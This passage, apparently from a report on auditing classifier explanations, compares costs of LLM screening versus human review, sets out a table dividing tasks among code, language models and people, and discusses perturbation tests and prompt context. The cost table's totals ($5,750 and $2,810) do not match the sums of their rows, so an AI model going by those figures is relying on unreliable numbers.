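| Screener (Opus 5.5, batch) | $600 | $600 |
| Reviewing every flag | $3,800 | $860 |
| Checking 2,000 unflagged cases | $1,330 | $1,330 |
| Total | $5,750 | $2,810 |

Human reviewers account for 89% of the first total and 78% of the second, and doctors or loan officers would cost much more than $20 an hour. Each percentage point of false flags adds 490 reviews, or about $330. Replacing Opus with Fable adds $600, so the switch would save money if it reduced the false-flag rate by two percentage points.

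Using several screeners and sending their disagreements to a person might not save work. Three strong judges disagreed on 10.3% of the 234 database queries. At the same rate, a person would have to review 5,150 disagreements in this audit, plus the cases that all three judges flagged.

### Dividing the work

The evidence supports some parts of this division better than others.

| Task | Who or what should do it | Evidence |
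|---|---|---|
| Add scores, rank features, compare signs | Code | Tested on narratives |
| Extract the claims from a narrative | Language model | Tested, with some errors |
| Judge whether a label fits the text | Language model, then a person | Tested without attributions |
| Judge whether high-scoring words make sense | Language model | Inference: no measured precision or recall |
| Group cases that share a cause | Language model and code | Tested on sounds, inference for flags on text |
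| Confirm that a feature caused predictions | Code that alters inputs and reruns the classifier | Tested on known shortcuts, inference as a follow-up to a screener's flags |
| Decide whether a pattern is acceptable | People | A judgement about the classifier's purpose |

Code can choose which scores the screener receives, as well as do the arithmetic. Pratama and Tseng gave the screener only four of the 17 features in each credit application, but they report that the median application needed six to account for 80% of the total size of its scores. A program could instead add features until they reach 80%. This might leave out a weak but revealing feature, and a long film review would probably need many more than six words.

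A program that tests a flagged word such as "Tuesday" by adding or deleting it should also add or delete other words about as common, because some classifiers' outputs shift after almost any change. When Pratama and Tseng altered their classifier's inputs by about 1%, the predicted probability of default moved by 0.078 on average and by as much as 0.328. A shift of 0.08 after changing one suspicious feature would therefore be weak evidence against that feature.

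People can put some of what they know, such as the rule behind the labels, into the prompt before screening starts. This could prevent some false flags, but it needs testing too. When Liu, Wu and Fang gave their judges a fuller description of the BIRD database, gpt-5.4-mini's false alarms fell from 17.0% to 11.3% of all questions, but Qwen caught 78% of the wrong reference queries, down from 85%.
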